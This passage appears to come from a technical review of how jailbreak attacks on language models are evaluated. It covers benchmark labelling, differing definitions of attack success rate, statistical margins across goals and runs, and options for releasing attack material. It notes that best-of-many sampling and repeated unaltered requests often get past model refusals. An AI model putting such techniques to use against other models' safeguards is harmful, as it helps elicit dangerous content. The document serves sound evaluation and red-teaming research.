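Critics also question the benchmarks' labels and openness. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that JailbreakBench supplies 300 examples for checking its judge but no chance-corrected measure of agreement among the human raters on each prompt. Chao and colleagues report only that their three experts agreed about 95 per cent of the time overall. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, object that developers can train models on public prompts and optimise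 against public judges. JailbreakBench forbids submissions from using its judge, but it cannot prevent developers from training on its goals.

Maple and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure how jailbreaks change each model's replies. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent overall, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks, possibly because they recognised the format or failed to understand the altered request.

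The judge's error rate may still differ between the two conditions, as it can between targets, because jailbreaks often change the style of a reply. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

### Different quantities with the same name

If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and succeeds exactly once on each, the attack success rate is 1 per cent by attempt and 100 per cent by goal. It is zero if a goal counts as achieved only when every attempt works. Comparing one study's 1 per cent with another's 100 per cent is meaningless if the studies count success differently.

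Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often contain this mistake. They liken it to judging a new drug by its patients' two-year survival and an old drug by three-year survival. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair, because the two figures measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for GCG on Llama 2 13B. The new method generated eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that looked most harmful. GCG got one reply from its final attack string. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, it will work at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. They suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search.

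They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unaltered, 50 times each with highly random sampling. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on the same model with roughly 50 tries, and most scored below 60. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate. Still, researchers who propose a new jailbreak should show that it beats repeatedly sending the unaltered request.

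In another experiment, the success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20 per cent under most sampling settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. An evaluator could therefore conclude that more random sampling makes the model more vulnerable or that it makes little difference, depending on which rate they report.

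Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define success, the range of goals, the attacker's limits and the way attempts combine into one score. They warn that correcting a comparison afterwards is often impossible unless the original researchers kept detailed logs.

### Uncertainty across goals and runs

Suppose an attacker again makes 100 attempts at each of 50 goals, but always succeeds on half the goals and never on the other half. The success rate is 50 per cent, and if the 5,000 attempts were independent, its 95 per cent margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But after the first attempt at a goal, the other 99 add no information about how the attacker would do on new goals. The evaluator therefore effectively has 50 independent observations, and the margin is about 14 points.

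A simple way to allow for this is to calculate the success rate $\hat{p}_i$ for each goal, then measure how much these rates vary. With $n$ goals and an average rate of $\bar{p}$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i-\bar{p})^2}$$

The 95 per cent interval is roughly $\bar{p}$ plus or minus two standard errors. For a success rate by goal, $\hat{p}_i$ is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. If every goal has the same result, the formula gives a misleading margin of zero. For example, if an attacker breaks all 50 goals, an exact interval extends down to about 93 per cent.

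This method treats the goals as a random sample from a wider set. An evaluator who cares only about those 50 goals needs to account only for the variation between attempts at each goal. Benchmark goals are rarely a random sample of what real attackers want, so even the wider interval leaves out some uncertainty.

Most cases fall between complete independence and complete repetition. If an evaluator makes $m$ attempts at each of $n$ goals, and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same goal, the attempts are worth about

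$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of 0.62 between runs on the undefended model. At that correlation, their 300 attempts at 100 goals are worth about 134 independent ones. Even 10,000 attempts at the same goals would be worth only about 160. They report an interval of 69 to 79 per cent for the search's success rate, which is what 300 independent attempts would give. Allowing for the correlation widens it to about 67 to 81.

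Comparing results goal by goal helps here, as it does with fixed attack sets. One of their defences lowered the search's success rate from 74 to 65 per cent, and the two intervals overlapped slightly. But 43 attempts succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. If the attempts were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about three times in 10,000. The attempts are correlated, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

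Evaluators also need several complete runs of an attack generator to support a claim about it. Suppose three separately trained attackers succeed on 60, 70 and 80 per cent of goals. The average is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the training method's average success rate runs from about 45 to 95 per cent. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend averaging over at least three seeds. Three runs can show that results vary but give a poor estimate of how much, so evaluators should publish each run's result as well as the average.

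Running more attempts does not remove the judge's errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 replies, most of which a second judge classified as successful attacks. Counting these as failures would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for each affected defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also report a range, counting every unscored reply first as a failure and then as a success.

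Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for individual types of harm because they could not calculate adequate margins of error. They had only 24 original requests for each type, and their judge made too many mistakes. With 24 independent requests, a measured rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even before accounting for the judge's mistakes. Turning the same requests into more jailbreaks narrows the margin less than adding new requests would.

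### What evaluators should release

Outsiders need some of the original material to check a result, but that material may also help attackers. Evaluators have four main options.

| Option | Who can replay the attacks | Who can rerun the generator | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Anyone | Criminals can use the material and developers can train on it |
| Controlled access | Approved reviewers | Approved reviewers, if they receive the generator | Everyone else has to trust the reviewers |
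| Independent rerun | Nobody outside | Outsiders, using a reconstruction | A different result is hard to explain |
| Summary statistics | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | Readers have to trust the evaluator |

Chao and colleagues chose to release their attacks in full after sharing them with leading AI companies. They argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information the prompts were meant to elicit, and that developers could make models safer by training them on the prompts. The first argument does not apply to a private attacker such as GPT-Red.

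The second depends on the goals. One of HarmBench's researchers spent ten minutes searching for answers to each of 20 randomly chosen goals from AdvBench, an older collection, and found answers for half. They found none for 20 HarmBench goals that came with specific background information. Training models on the prompts, as the third suggests, would make the benchmark less useful for testing those models.

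Releasing an attacker model is riskier than releasing its prompts. A developer can block known prompts, but the attacker model can write new ones. Published prompts remain dangerous for longer when the target has open weights, because nobody can fix every copy. With a commercial service, an evaluator can wait to publish them until the provider has fixed the weakness.

Maple and colleagues publish overall results, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but give only authorised reviewers access to the attack prompts and code. They considered the worst realistic harm from each disclosure because they could not undo it. So far, a member organisation of MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, has reviewed the attack code. This check is useful, but a reviewer from outside the consortium would be more independent.

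Independent reruns need less cooperation from the original researchers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplements 30 published attacks, eight of them from the papers' text alone. The researchers first checked each reported result using the original paper's settings and definition of success. They then ran all the attacks with the same judge, GPT-4o, to compare them. Because GPT-4o is a commercial model, later researchers may be unable to repeat the comparison exactly.

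*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that academic researchers should prioritize reproducible work on open models over high success rates against proprietary ones. This would make results easier to check, but the public also needs to know how well commercial systems resist attack. Researchers could run the same attack on both, keeping a copy of the open model for later checks and recording the date of the commercial test.

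Summary statistics carry the least risk of misuse, but a single success rate gives readers almost nothing to check. Evaluators could also publish a table that lists each attempt's number, a code number for its goal and the judge's verdict. Readers could then calculate the success rate per attempt or per goal, and the margins of error, without seeing any prompts. They still couldn't tell whether the verdicts were correct, so a few approved reviewers would need to read a sample of the replies.
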